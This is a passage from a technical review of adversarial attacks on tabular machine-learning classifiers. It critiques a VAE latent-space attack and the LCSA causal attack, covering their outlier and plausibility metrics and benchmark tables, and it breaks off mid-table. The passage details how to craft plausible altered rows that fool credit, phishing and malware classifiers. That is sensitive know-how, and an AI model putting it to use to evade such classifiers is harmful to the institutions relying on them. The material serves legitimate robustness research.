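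He and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the attack uses the head. They write in one place that it does not, and in another that gradients from the head's loss pass back to the latent code. Neither the attack loss nor the algorithm's loop includes the head, so it seems to affect only training.

### The comparison with a GAN

He and colleagues also measured how well a GAN rebuilds rows, on three of the datasets.

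| Dataset | R², VAE | R², GAN | Category accuracy, VAE | Category accuracy, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.968 | 0.866 | 98.6% | 11.6% |
| Phishing | 0.832 | 0.449 | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| PenDigits | 0.942 | 0.695 | none | none |

The VAE did much better, as expected, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction and a GAN's does not. But the GAN's 11.6% on Adult is suspiciously low. Always returning the most common category in each column would probably score far higher. He and colleagues note that ordinary tabular GANs have no encoder, but they don't explain how they found a latent code for each row they rebuilt.

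The GAN beat the VAE on one measure, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the rebuilt phishing rows. Accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points with the GAN's rows, compared with 1.8 points with the VAE's, even though the GAN preserved less than half of the variation in the numeric columns.

He and colleagues did not attack through the GAN because it had no encoder. They leave GAN designs with an added encoder, such as Zhao and colleagues' inverter, to future work. Their results favour a VAE for reconstructing rows, but they don't show that VAE attacks are better than GAN attacks. In the 2024 experiments with trained generators, AdvWGAN beat AdvTVAE on every dataset.

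### Attempts to change fewer columns

The attack on the neural network trained on Adult changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 columns. The coordinates of a code do not correspond to individual columns, so a small step in one coordinate can change age, income and employment type together. He and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the number of columns changed.

One was a penalty on the number of changed columns. A count has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation that sums

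σ( 20 · |change| − 0.1 )

over the columns, where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The penalty's weight ran from 0.01 to 1. At a weight of 1, the attack changed 4.88 columns, slightly more than without the penalty, and its success rate rose from 51% to 54%.

He and colleagues suggest that the smooth penalty favours small changes over no change, and that the latent space links the columns. The formula may be another cause. An unchanged column scores 0.48, and one that has moved by 0.5 scores almost exactly 1. Around that point the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.001, so the penalty acts mainly on columns that have barely moved and hardly pushes clearly changed ones back towards their original values.

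Next they penalised the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes:

| Weight of the L1 penalty | Success rate | Columns changed | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 4.66 | 4.45 |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 4.59 | 4.27 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 4.53 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 29.0% | 4.55 | 2.55 |

The strongest penalty cut the total change by 43% but the number of changed columns by only 0.11. It also reduced the number of successful attacks by more than 40%.

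Reconstruction error could explain why the number of changed columns hardly moves. Adult has four numeric columns, and the decoder estimates each of them, so it will seldom return the exact original value. If any difference counts as a change, decoding a row without an attack changes about four numeric columns and 0.1 categorical ones. That would account for 4.1 of the 4.66 changed columns, and no penalty on δ or on the decoded row can remove those changes. He et al. do not state how large a difference has to be to count, so this is a guess.

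The last remedy was a greedy search after the attack. It ranked the changed columns by how much they contributed to the misclassification, then tried undoing the changes one at a time, as long as the sample was still misclassified. Across all the datasets and classifiers, it reduced the number of changed columns in only one case, the neural network for phishing addresses.

He et al. conclude that most of the changes are essential. But with κ at 0, the attack stops as soon as the row crosses the boundary, so undoing even an unimportant change may move it back across. A larger κ would give the greedy search a margin for undoing changes, but they did not try one.

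They nevertheless argue that the VAE has built-in control over sparsity, because similar rows have nearby codes and the attack keeps δ short. But the attack changed 39% of the columns, which is weak support for this claim. Mathov and colleagues' attack, which never decodes the row, changed an average of 2.27 of 52 columns on Home Credit, although that was a different dataset.

### Which constraints the attack enforces

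Of the constraints on a table row, the attack strictly enforces only one:

| Requirement | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Every category is a legal one | enforced by taking the likeliest category |
| Values and combinations are typical of real rows | encouraged by the VAE's training |
| The altered row is close to the original | encouraged by the penalty on δ, but only from the decoded row onwards |
| Numbers are whole or positive where they should be | not enforced |
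| Immutable features keep their values | not enforced |
| Columns obey rules such as "average ≤ maximum" | not enforced |
| Few columns change | not enforced, and the attempted penalties failed |

The decoder can output a legal value for every categorical feature and still produce an invalid row. If a table stores employment type as three yes-or-no columns, the decoder treats each column as a separate feature and may set two of them to yes.

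He and colleagues deliberately left out rules about meaning, such as which features are immutable, so that the attack would work on any table without expert knowledge. They propose adding such rules in future. Without them, the loan applicant's age may change from 41 to 40.3 just because the VAE reconstructed it imprecisely, and may change further as δ grows.

Existing methods could fill some of these gaps. C-CHVAE's decoder leaves protected columns out of its output, and a constraint repair layer can enforce linear rules. An attacker would have to build these methods into the search, because correcting a sample afterwards could make the classifier predict its true label again.

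## 2025: how success and plausibility were measured

He and colleagues compared their VAE attack with four others, on the same six datasets and three classifiers. They attacked 500 test rows from each of four datasets, 497 from Covertype and about 150 from German Credit. The other attacks were:

- FGSM and PGD, which change the columns directly.
- Latent PGD, the attack by Stutz and colleagues, which applies PGD to the code.
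- DeltaZ, the multiplicative version of LatentPoison, which works only when there are two labels.

Latent PGD, DeltaZ and the new attack all used the same VAE, so any difference between their results comes from their search methods. However, DeltaZ is the weaker of LatentPoison's two versions.

### Success rate, outlier rate and IDSR

The attack success rate is the share of attacked rows that the classifier mislabels after the attack. This definition would count rows that the classifier already got wrong as successes, but He and colleagues seem to have left them out. The German Credit test set has 200 rows, and at the accuracy they report, a classifier would get about 149 of them right, which is close to the number they attacked.

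He and colleagues did not exclude successes caused by reconstruction error alone, or measure how many there were. Their *TabAttackBench* includes random noise as a baseline, but their evaluation of the VAE attack has no such control.

To measure plausibility, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the distance of a point v from the centre of a dataset:

MD(v) = √( (v − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m) )

Here m is the average of the data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose income and average transaction both have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, and a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in both columns has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average in income and one below in average transaction has a distance of 3.16,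 because that combination is rare. The straight-line distance from m is 1.41 for both.

He and colleagues apply this formula to latent codes instead of columns. They compute the average and covariance from the codes of the training data, and they test the perturbed code, z + δ.

A code counts as an outlier if its squared distance exceeds a threshold. If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with k coordinates, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, for example, 95% of points have a squared distance below 5.99. The corresponding thresholds for this study's codes of 8 and 16 numbers are 15.5 and 26.3. The outlier rate is the share of altered rows whose codes are outliers.

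The in-distribution success rate (IDSR) combines the two measures:

IDSR = success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

### Results

On Adult, with the ordinary neural network as the target, the percentages were:

| Attack | Success rate | Outlier rate | IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| PGD | 95.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Latent PGD | 59.2 | 79.4 | 12.2 |
| DeltaZ | 73.4 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| VAE attack | 51.0 | 16.5 | 42.6 |

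FGSM fooled the classifier almost twice as often as the VAE attack, but most of its rows were outliers. The VAE attack produced about twice as many rows as FGSM that both fooled the classifier and passed the outlier test, and DeltaZ produced even more.

Latent PGD had the highest outlier rate, even though it used the same VAE. Searching the latent space is therefore not enough to keep codes in the distribution, and how far they move also matters. Latent PGD could shift each of the 16 coordinates by up to 0.5, so its perturbations could be up to 2.0 long. The VAE attack's perturbations averaged 0.85 in length in a separate tuning experiment with the same λ.

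The next table covers all 18 pairs of dataset and classifier. The columns headed "direct" give the better result from FGSM and PGD.

| Dataset and classifier | Success, direct | Success, VAE attack | IDSR, direct | IDSR, latent PGD | IDSR, DeltaZ | IDSR, VAE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary network | 95.8 | 51.0 | 20.8 | 12.2 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Adult, soft tree | 92.0 | 49.4 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
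| Adult, TabTransformer | 80.2 | 29.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| Phishing, ordinary network | 96.8 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Phishing, soft tree | 83.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 99.8 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| German Credit, ordinary network | 98.7 | 9.4 | 70.4 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| German Credit, soft tree | 100.0 | 11.1 | 32.5 | 14.4 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
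| German Credit, TabTransformer | 90.5 | 13.4 | 69.4 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| Electricity, ordinary network | 62.6 | 80.2 | 62.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 77.8 |
| Electricity, soft tree | 61.8 | 88.8 | 61.8 | 73.4 | 64.8 | 84.8 |
| Electricity, TabTransformer | 61.8 | 82.8 | 61.8 | 69.4 | 61.6 | 81.0 |
| PenDigits, ordinary network | 85.4 | 90.8 | 85.0 | 61.8 | n/a | 85.8 |
| PenDigits, soft tree | 85.0 | 53.8 | 84.8 | 70.6 | n/a | 51.4 |
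| PenDigits, TabTransformer | 74.0 | 97.4 | 73.8 | 65.6 | n/a | 89.0 |
| Covertype, ordinary network | 95.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | n/a | 56.7 |
| Covertype, soft tree | 99.8 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 52.1 | n/a | 62.4 |
| Covertype, TabTransformer | 91.8 | 99.0 | 6.8 | 56.7 | n/a | 72.6 |

The VAE attack beat both direct attacks on IDSR in 14 of the 18 pairs, and on raw success in seven. One of the 14 is practically a tie, at 85.8% to 85.0%, a difference of four rows out of 500.

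The VAE attack's 14 wins have two causes. Nine are on Adult, phishing addresses and Covertype, which have many categorical columns, and there the direct attacks mostly produced outliers. The other five are on Electricity, which has one categorical column, and PenDigits, which has none. There the VAE attack won because it fooled the classifier more often. At most 0.5% of the direct attacks' rows were outliers on these two datasets, a smaller share than for the VAE attack. By this measure, a VAE makes rows more plausible only when the table has many categorical columns.

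He and colleagues say that their attack always had the best or second-best IDSR among the VAE-based methods. It was the best in 11 pairs. There were only two such methods on PenDigits and Covertype, so ranking second there meant ranking last, as the attack did against the soft tree on PenDigits.

They attribute DeltaZ's low success rate against the TabTransformer on Adult (3.8%) partly to how its multiplicative changes interact with that kind of network. But DeltaZ succeeded against TabTransformers on 85.8% of phishing addresses and 62.2% of Electricity rows, so the cause is probably specific to Adult.

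### The losses on German Credit and PenDigits

On German Credit, the VAE-based attacks succeeded on at most 18.1% of rows, while FGSM and PGD succeeded on at least 87.8%. He and colleagues blame the VAE's poor reconstruction of this small dataset.

The VAE got nearly three categories wrong in an average row, which should make classifiers err more often. Yet the classifiers still gave most of the decoded rows their original label, even after an attack. This is probably because a VAE with so little training returns fairly typical rows whatever the code, so changing the code has little effect on the prediction. The attack's fixed λ may also have stopped the search too early, but latent PGD, which has no distance penalty, did only slightly better.

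On PenDigits, the VAE attack was outperformed only against the soft decision tree, where its success rate was 53.8%. He et al. do not explain why. The VAE itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the VAE attack reached 90.8% and 97.4% against the other two classifiers, and latent PGD reached 74.4% against the soft decision tree.

The difference may come from how the two searches use the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its steps are the same size however small the gradient is. The VAE attack balances the gradient against a penalty on distance, and if the soft tree's output changes slowly, the penalty can outweigh the gradient before the code reaches the decision boundary. The pattern is the same for phishing addresses, where latent PGD succeeds against the soft tree 92.8% of the time and the VAE attack 74.4%.

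### How strong were FGSM and PGD?

He and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD a budget of 0.5, which they describe as half of each column's range. But they standardised the numeric columns, and on that scale 0.5 is half a standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, a budget of half the range would let the loan applicant's income change by 100,000, while half a standard deviation would let it change by 10,000.

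They chose the budget by grid search but did not state what the search maximised. If it was the success rate, they tuned the direct attacks for one measure and compared them on another. A smaller budget would probably have fooled the classifiers less often but produced fewer outliers, and the attacks' IDSR might have been higher. *TabAttackBench* tests seven budgets between 0.01 and 1.0, and the best IDSR across such a range would have been a fairer comparison.

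FGSM also uses its whole budget on every row, while the VAE attack looks for the smallest latent change that works. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of searching the latent space from the effect of stopping at the decision boundary. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the L2 distance, on the columns would have separated them. *TabAttackBench* (He et al.) found that attacks of this kind gave more realistic rows than FGSM and PGD but succeeded less often.

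Categorical columns put FGSM and PGD at a further disadvantage. In a yes-or-no column coded as 0 or 1, a change of 0.5 produces a value exactly halfway between them. He and colleagues note that such values need rounding but don't say how they rounded 0.5. Rounding it down would make FGSM leave every 0 unchanged, while rounding it up could make FGSM turn many 0s into 1s at once. The phishing data has 28 of these columns, and every row that FGSM and PGD produced from it was an outlier.

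He and colleagues discuss CAA in their review of earlier work, but they did not test it or any other direct attack designed for tables. Their results show that a VAE attack usually gives more plausible rows than an image attack applied to a table with few adjustments, but not whether it would also beat CAA or CaFA.

### An outlier test in the attack's own latent space

The outlier test and the attack use the same VAE's latent space. The attack's penalty on δ keeps the perturbed code close to the code of a real row, and most codes of real rows pass the test. The attack therefore partly optimises for a low outlier rate. FGSM and PGD did not use this space, and nothing in either method keeps its samples near the centre of it.

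He and colleagues also plot the original and perturbed codes together and take their near-perfect overlap as confirmation that the samples fit the data. But codes that have hardly moved will overlap with the originals even if the decoded rows don't fit the data.

For the VAE attack, the outlier test is applied to the perturbed latent code, z + δ, rather than the finished row. The decoder could turn an ordinary code into an impossible applicant, with an average transaction of 230 and a maximum of 200, without changing the outlier rate. Rows from FGSM and PGD have no latent code, so He and colleagues presumably ran the encoder on them, although they do not describe this step. Encoding the finished rows from every attack would at least treat the attacks alike. A detector independent of the attacker's VAE would be fairer still, and a comparison published in 2026 used one.

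A more basic problem is that the Mahalanobis distance treats the codes as one cloud that is densest in the middle, whereas the classification head trains the VAE to put rows with different labels in separate clusters. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the codes of people who repay cluster around 0.98 and those of people who default cluster around −0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the groups are the same size, the codes average 0 and have an overall standard deviation of 1.

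| Code | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nearest cluster's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 standard deviations |

By this test, a code of 0 is the most ordinary, but almost no real rows lie near it. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary may well end in such a gap, and the result would count as a success under the outlier rate.

### A distance compared with a squared threshold

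Another problem is that the formula in the October 2025 revision of the preprint by He and colleagues compares the distance with the chi-squared threshold, which applies to the squared distance. The applicant with a high income and a low average transaction has a distance of 3.16 and a squared distance of 10. The threshold in two dimensions is 5.99, so she is an outlier under the correct test but passes the printed one. For a code of 16 numbers, the correct test rejects distances above 5.13, while the printed one rejects only those above 26.3.

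This may be just a misprint, since the formula in *TabAttackBench*, which has the same lead author, squares the distance. But it may be more than that, because on Electricity, FGSM fooled the ordinary neural network on 298 rows and none of them was flagged as an outlier. A correct test at the 95% level should flag about 5% of unaltered rows, or about 15 out of 298. However, the 5% figure assumes Gaussian codes, and codes that fall into clusters can have fewer extreme values.

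If the implementation used the unsquared distance, every reported outlier rate is either correct or too low, because any sample that fails the lenient test would also fail the strict one. The error could change the comparison between attacks, since FGSM's rate of 78.2% on Adult can rise by at most 21.8 points, while the VAE attack's rate of 16.5% could rise much further. Reporting the outlier rate of unaltered rows would have helped to show which distance was used.

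### Does the product count the right rows?

IDSR is meant to be the share of rows that fool the classifier and are not outliers. Multiplying the success rate by the non-outlier rate gives that share only if success and outlier status are independent. Suppose an attack on 100 rows has 50 successes and 20 outliers. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, but the true share is 30% if all 20 outliers are among the successes and 50% if none are.

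Independence is unlikely, because the rows that an attack moves furthest are often the most likely both to change label and to be outliers. When this happens, the formula's result is too high.

The reported numbers suggest that He and colleagues did not calculate IDSR this way. They appear to have calculated IDSR as a share of all attacked rows, but the outlier rate as a share of successful attacks only. On Adult, the VAE attack succeeded against the ordinary neural network on 51.0% of the 500 rows, or 255 rows. Its IDSR of 42.6% corresponds to 213 rows, and the remaining 42 are 16.5% of 255, which matches the reported outlier rate. A rate counted over all 500 rows could not be 16.5%, because it would have to be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. The VAE attack's other results on the five larger datasets fit the same pattern, and every IDSR on the datasets with 500 attacked rows is a multiple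 of 0.2.

So the outlier rates probably describe only the successful samples. If they do, the product is exactly the share of rows that meet both conditions. IDSR is then a sound count despite its printed definition, and its weakness is the outlier test.

### Does a VAE guarantee plausible rows?

He and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust their samples, claiming that the KL term provides a "probabilistic guarantee" that they stay on the manifold.

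Training a VAE maximizes the evidence lower bound, which is a lower bound on log p(x) averaged over the real rows in the training data. A high value means that the model assigns high probability to real rows, but it does not guarantee that every row the model can produce is realistic.

A hypothetical model that generates perfectly realistic applicants 90% of the time and impossible ones the other 10% gives each real row 0.9 times the probability that a perfect model would. Its average log probability is therefore lower by only −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which is the same as the loss from putting a probability of 0.90 on the correct employment type in a single column. Training puts little pressure on the model to stop generating impossible applicants, even though they make up a tenth of its output.

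An attacker also searches for codes whose decoded rows the classifier gets wrong, rather than sampling at random. A classifier is more likely to be wrong about rows unlike any in its training data, so even if 99% of the codes near the loan applicant's decode to sensible rows, the search may find the other 1%. A statement about typical samples would therefore not cover samples selected for being misclassified.

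The argument also assumes that the codes of real data follow the prior, without the kind of mismatch that Khan and Storkey describe. In the example with two clusters, such a mismatch can go unnoticed because the codes have the same average and standard deviation as the prior. The prior's most probable code is 0, but almost no real rows have codes near 0, so the decoder has had little training there. It still outputs a row for that code, perhaps a blend of an applicant who repays and one who defaults.

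Even in a region well covered by the data, a high probability does not ensure that a row makes sense. Zhou and colleagues criticise standard attacks for producing changes that are statistically likely but semantically inconsistent. For example, a row whose average transaction is slightly above its maximum is impossible, but it can still have a high probability because both values are common and nearly all the other columns may be right.

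### Seven criteria for an imperceptible change

In their 2024 study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues listed seven properties that an altered row should have, including staying within the data distribution. The last column shows what they later reported for the VAE attack.

| Property | Requirement | Reported for the VAE attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | the row is close to the original | lengths of latent perturbations, and distances between rows on Adult only |
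| Sparsity | few columns change | number of changed columns on Adult |
| Deviation | the row fits the distribution of the data | outlier rate for every dataset |
| Sensitivity | columns with a narrow spread change little | not measured |
| Immutability | fixed columns keep their values | not measured |
| Feasibility | values stay in a practical range | not measured |
| Feature interdependency | related columns still agree, such as age and age group | not measured |

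Sensitivity is the sum, over the numeric columns, of each change divided by that column's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 and average transactions one of 40, then raising the loan applicant's income by 2,000 adds 0.1, while raising her average transaction by 40 adds 1. He and colleagues argue that the VAE attack accounts for sensitivity because they standardise the columns first. Standardising puts reconstruction errors on a common scale, but the attack loss penalises only movement in the latent space, so it does not directly discourage a large change to a column with a small standard deviation.

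Studies have also defined deviation in different ways. In the 2024 study, it is the Mahalanobis distance between the altered row and the original row. In the evaluation of the VAE attack, it is the distance between the altered row's code and the centre of the training data. The two definitions can give different results for an unusual applicant. If she is already far from the centre, a tiny change leaves her an outlier by the second definition, even though she has hardly moved by the first. An attack could even improve its outlier rate by making unusual people look more average.

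*TabAttackBench* combines the first four properties in a single score, where lower values mean subtler attacks. The score is the harmonic mean of the average L2 distance, the share of columns changed, the outlier rate and the sensitivity, with the distance and the sensitivity scaled to between 0 and 1. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its smallest value, so an attack can score well even if it changes every column. For example, if such an attack has a scaled distance and sensitivity of 0.5 each, it scores 0.57 with an outlier rate of 50%, but 0.04, close to the best possible, with an outlier rate of 1%.

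## 2026: comparison on structural consistency, detection and transfer

He and colleagues compared their VAE attack only with image attacks and other latent searches, and judged its plausibility in the VAE's own latent space. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Zhou and colleagues compared it with CaFA, CAPGD and MOEVA, all designed for tables, and with their own attack, LCSA (likelihood-constrained structural attack), which did best. They also added an independent outlier detector. They call the VAE attack Adv-VAE, which is easy to confuse with AdvTVAE, the trained generator from 2024.

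### The objection to VAEs

Zhou and colleagues argue that a VAE learns which values occur together but not which column determines which. Income determines a person's tax bracket, for example, not the other way round. Suppose the bank also records tax brackets, and the upper bracket starts at 60,000. If the loan applicant claims an income of 65,000, her bracket has to change too. A VAE has learned that high incomes and the upper bracket go together, so a latent step towards the upper bracket will usually raise her income. But it may put her in the upper bracket while raising her income only to 58,000, which is too low for that bracket.

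This objection applies more to changing a row than to judging whether one is valid. A model can reject an income of 58,000 in the upper bracket solely because that combination doesn't occur, and an accurate model of the joint distribution captures this whichever column determines the other. The direction of dependence matters once an attacker has changed one column and must decide which others to change.

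### How LCSA changes a row

LCSA uses a structural causal model (SCM), which computes each column from its parent columns plus noise. Zhou and colleagues train ten of these models on random subsamples of the data. In each model, a small neural network predicts every column from its parents, and the choice of parents is also learned during training. A penalty discourages loops, in which a column would be its own ancestor, and LCSA keeps only the strongest 10% of the possible links.

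The attack then changes column j by

δⱼ = νⱼ + average over the models of [ fⱼ(altered parents) − fⱼ(original parents) ]

where νⱼ is a change the attacker makes directly and fⱼ is the network that predicts column j. The second part passes changes on from parents to children, which Zhou and colleagues call a ripple.

Suppose the models give the applicant a 5% probability of being in the upper bracket at an income of 52,000 and 90% at 65,000. Raising her income to 65,000 shifts the difference, 0.85, from the lower bracket to the upper one. Her bracket changes from (1, 0) to (0.15, 0.85), so the finished row puts her in the upper bracket. Changing the bracket directly does not change her income, because income is not a child of the bracket.

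The ripple uses the difference between two predictions rather than the prediction itself. If the attacker changes nothing, both predictions are the same and the row does not change. LCSA therefore has no reconstruction error.

A structural score measures how badly a row fits the models. Each numeric column adds its squared prediction error divided by twice its usual variance, and each categorical column adds the negative logarithm of its value's predicted probability. Moving the applicant to the upper bracket at 52,000 would raise the bracket's part of the score from 0.05 to 3.0. At 65,000, the upper bracket would add only 0.11.

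LCSA searches for the change that most increases the classifier's loss without raising the total score by more than a budget γ. In the main tests, γ is the median score of the training rows. This budget is fairly lenient because a typical row can double its score and still pass.

The ripple also helps the search. If the classifier uses the tax bracket but not income, the gradient for income is zero in PGD, so PGD doesn't change income. LCSA can change it because its gradient for income includes income's effect on the bracket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ripple and ran PGD with the same averaged embeddings for categories, robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 23.3% on phishing addresses and from 58.0% to 93.1% on botnet traffic.

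The published algorithm has no step that keeps immutable features fixed, so a ripple could change one if its parents change. It also doesn't enforce rules between columns, which hold only to the extent that the networks have learned them.

### Robust accuracy

The tests cover five neural networks and five datasets: the four that Simonetto and colleagues used for CAA, and a malware dataset with 24,222 columns. Each attack had a distance budget of 0.5, measured in either the L2 or the L∞ norm. The table shows TabTransformer's percentage accuracy under the L2 budget.

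| Dataset | Clean | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.6 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 54.1 | 2.1 |
| LCLD | 69.5 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 33.7 | 27.9 | 57.2 | 5.1 |
| CTU | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| WIDS | 75.5 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 64.7 | 41.9 |
| Malware | 93.6 | 93.1 | 82.7 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 86.3 |

Adv-VAE beat PGD, an image attack, in 46 of the 50 combinations of dataset, network and budget, and tied in the other four. The VAE attack also did better than an image attack in 2025. However, CAPGD, a gradient attack built for tables that changes the columns directly, beat Adv-VAE in 42 combinations. Adv-VAE's only overall win was against TabTransformer on malware, under the L2 budget.

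Zhou and colleagues count 45 wins for LCSA. Four of these are ties on botnet traffic, where no attack lowered the accuracy at all.

### Was the VAE attack run fairly?

The team that ran Adv-VAE was promoting a rival attack, LCSA. According to the paper's appendix, they used the default settings from the original Adv-VAE publication. In that publication, He and colleagues chose the weight of the KL term separately for each dataset. The two studies share only the phishing address data, so it is unclear which weight the team used for the other four datasets. By contrast, LCSA's penalty weight, learning rate and number of iterations match the best values in a search on the same five datasets.

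The distance budget is another problem. The VAE attack limits movement in the latent space, not in the columns, and the appendix describes no step that brings its rows within the budget. Invalid samples count as correctly classified, so a row that exceeds the budget presumably counts as a failed attack, even if reconstruction error alone caused the excess. The malware data would be especially hard, because keeping 24,222 columns within an L2 distance of 0.5 requires a typical error per column of no more than about 0.003.

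On phishing addresses, the original VAE got an average of 1.3 categories wrong per row. Flipping one yes-or-no column moves a row by 1.0, twice the distance budget, so most of its rows should have failed. Yet Adv-VAE succeeded on about 70% of the addresses that TabTransformer had classified correctly. Either Adv-VAE's VAE was much more accurate than the original, or the budget did not apply to categories.

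LCSA's distance limit seems to apply only to numeric columns. For categories, the projection step only requires valid probabilities, and the final check covers the label and the structural score but not the distance. If CAPGD ran under its usual rules, in which switching a one-hot category counts as a distance of 1.41, LCSA could make changes that CAPGD could not.

Zhou and colleagues also apply the structural budget to every attack. Only LCSA tries to satisfy it, and the other attacks have no access to the models that define it. When LCSA ran without ripples, 26% to 44% of its samples exceeded the budget, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 4% for the full LCSA. The study doesn't report robust accuracy without the structural budget, so an unknown part of LCSA's lead comes from including that budget in the test.

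MOEVA's results are also weaker here than in earlier work. Simonetto and colleagues tested TabTransformer on phishing addresses, with the same clean accuracy and L2 budget, and found a robust accuracy of 18.2% under MOEVA and 10.9% under CAPGD. Here the figures are 54.1% and 11.3%. The structural budget might explain MOEVA's weaker result, but only if it rejected many of MOEVA's samples and almost none of CAPGD's.

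Some of the figures contradict each other. In the main results, every network keeps a robust accuracy of at least 94.9% against CAPGD on botnet traffic under the L2 budget. A separate test of different budgets gives 67.8% for the same setting, which is too low to be an average of the main results. For LCSA on phishing addresses with the tightest budgets, robust accuracy is 25.4% in the text but 62.1% in the accompanying plot. The ranking of the attacks may still be right, but the exact gaps between them are unreliable.

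### Data with known equations

With real data, nobody knows the true relations between columns. Zhou and colleagues therefore generated four artificial datasets of 10,000 rows and four numeric columns each. In the chain dataset, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 2, and the other columns follow from it, apart from a little noise:

x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁, x₄ = tanh(x₃)

The structural consistency error is the average difference between each column's value and the value its equation gives. Suppose a row starts with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 2.5 and x₄ = 0.99. If an attack raises only x₂, to 2.5, then x₂ is 0.5 too high for x₁, and x₃ is 0.5 too low for x₂. The error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. If the attack raises x₁ instead and adjusts the other three columns to match, the error stays at 0.

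In the collider data, two columns jointly determine a third. In the confounder data, one column determines two others, and the cyclic data contain a loop. The errors under the L2 budget were:

| Data | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| Collider | 2.15 | 1.92 | 1.05 | 2.28 | 1.82 | 0.11 |
| Confounder | 1.92 | 1.78 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 0.08 |
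| Cyclic | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 1.83 | 0.64 |

Despite its low error, LCSA was a weaker attack on the chain data than PGD or CAPGD. It left an accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 12.5% for PGD and 8.3% for CAPGD. Adv-VAE left 14.9%.

Using a VAE reduced the error by only 7% to 11% compared with PGD. This is surprisingly poor, because the chain data should suit a VAE very well. All four columns depend on x₁, so the rows lie close to a single curve. A decoder that had learned this curve would return rows near it for almost any change to the latent code. An average error of 1.28, when x₂ ranges only from about 0 to 4, suggests that the VAE had not learned the data properly. The reason may be default settings meant for larger tables.

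The errors also look too large for the distance budget. With every column scaled to between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can produce an error of at most roughly 1.7 on the chain data. CAPGD's average of 1.59 would mean nearly every row came close to this limit. Perhaps some samples in this test exceeded the budget.

Zhou and colleagues also introduced errors into LCSA's models to test how accurate they need to be. When they reversed the direction of links in the confounder data, robust accuracy stayed below 35%, but the consistency error rose as high as 9.2, far above that of any other attack. LCSA can therefore still fool the classifier with a wrong model, but the rows it produces are no longer plausible.

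Causal links between columns are difficult to learn correctly from real data. *TabFORGE* (2026), which introduces a foundation model for generating tables, compared generators that learn an explicit causal graph with generators that don't. On real datasets, the causal generators did not preserve the relations between columns especially well. One possible reason is that a mistake in the graph carries over into every column that depends on it.

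### Broken rules in real data

The rules that experts wrote for the five real datasets are a fairer test of plausibility because they do not depend on LCSA's models. The table gives the percentage of altered rows that broke at least one of these rules under the L2 budget, averaged over the five networks.

| Dataset | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 32.4 | 38.2 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 4.1 |
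| LCLD | 58.5 | 45.6 | 52.1 | 48.9 | 54.6 | 22.6 |
| CTU | 72.1 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 51.5 |
| WIDS | 45.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 34.6 | 43.5 | 13.1 |
| Malware | 25.2 | 32.8 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 7.5 |

Adv-VAE's samples broke rules more often than PGD's on three of the five datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's symmetric Gaussian assumptions, which they think cannot capture sharp rules. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the VAE's training enforces the rules.

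LCSA did best but still broke a rule in about half of the botnet rows. Its models predict each column approximately, but many rules are exact.

These rates apply to rows before any repair, which puts attacks that normally repair their output at a disadvantage. They are also hard to reconcile with results from 2021, when PGD broke the rules in every loan and botnet row and MOEVA found valid rows every time. Here PGD looks better and MOEVA much worse, so the two studies must have applied or measured the rules differently.

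### An outlier detector outside the VAE

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether a standard anomaly detector would notice the altered rows. They used an Isolation Forest, which splits the data again and again at random values of random columns. An unusual row ends up alone after only a few splits, while a typical row takes many. They trained one forest on the unaltered training data from each dataset, then ran it on the successful samples from all five networks. It flagged the following percentages:

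| Dataset | PGD | Adv-VAE | CaFA | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA |
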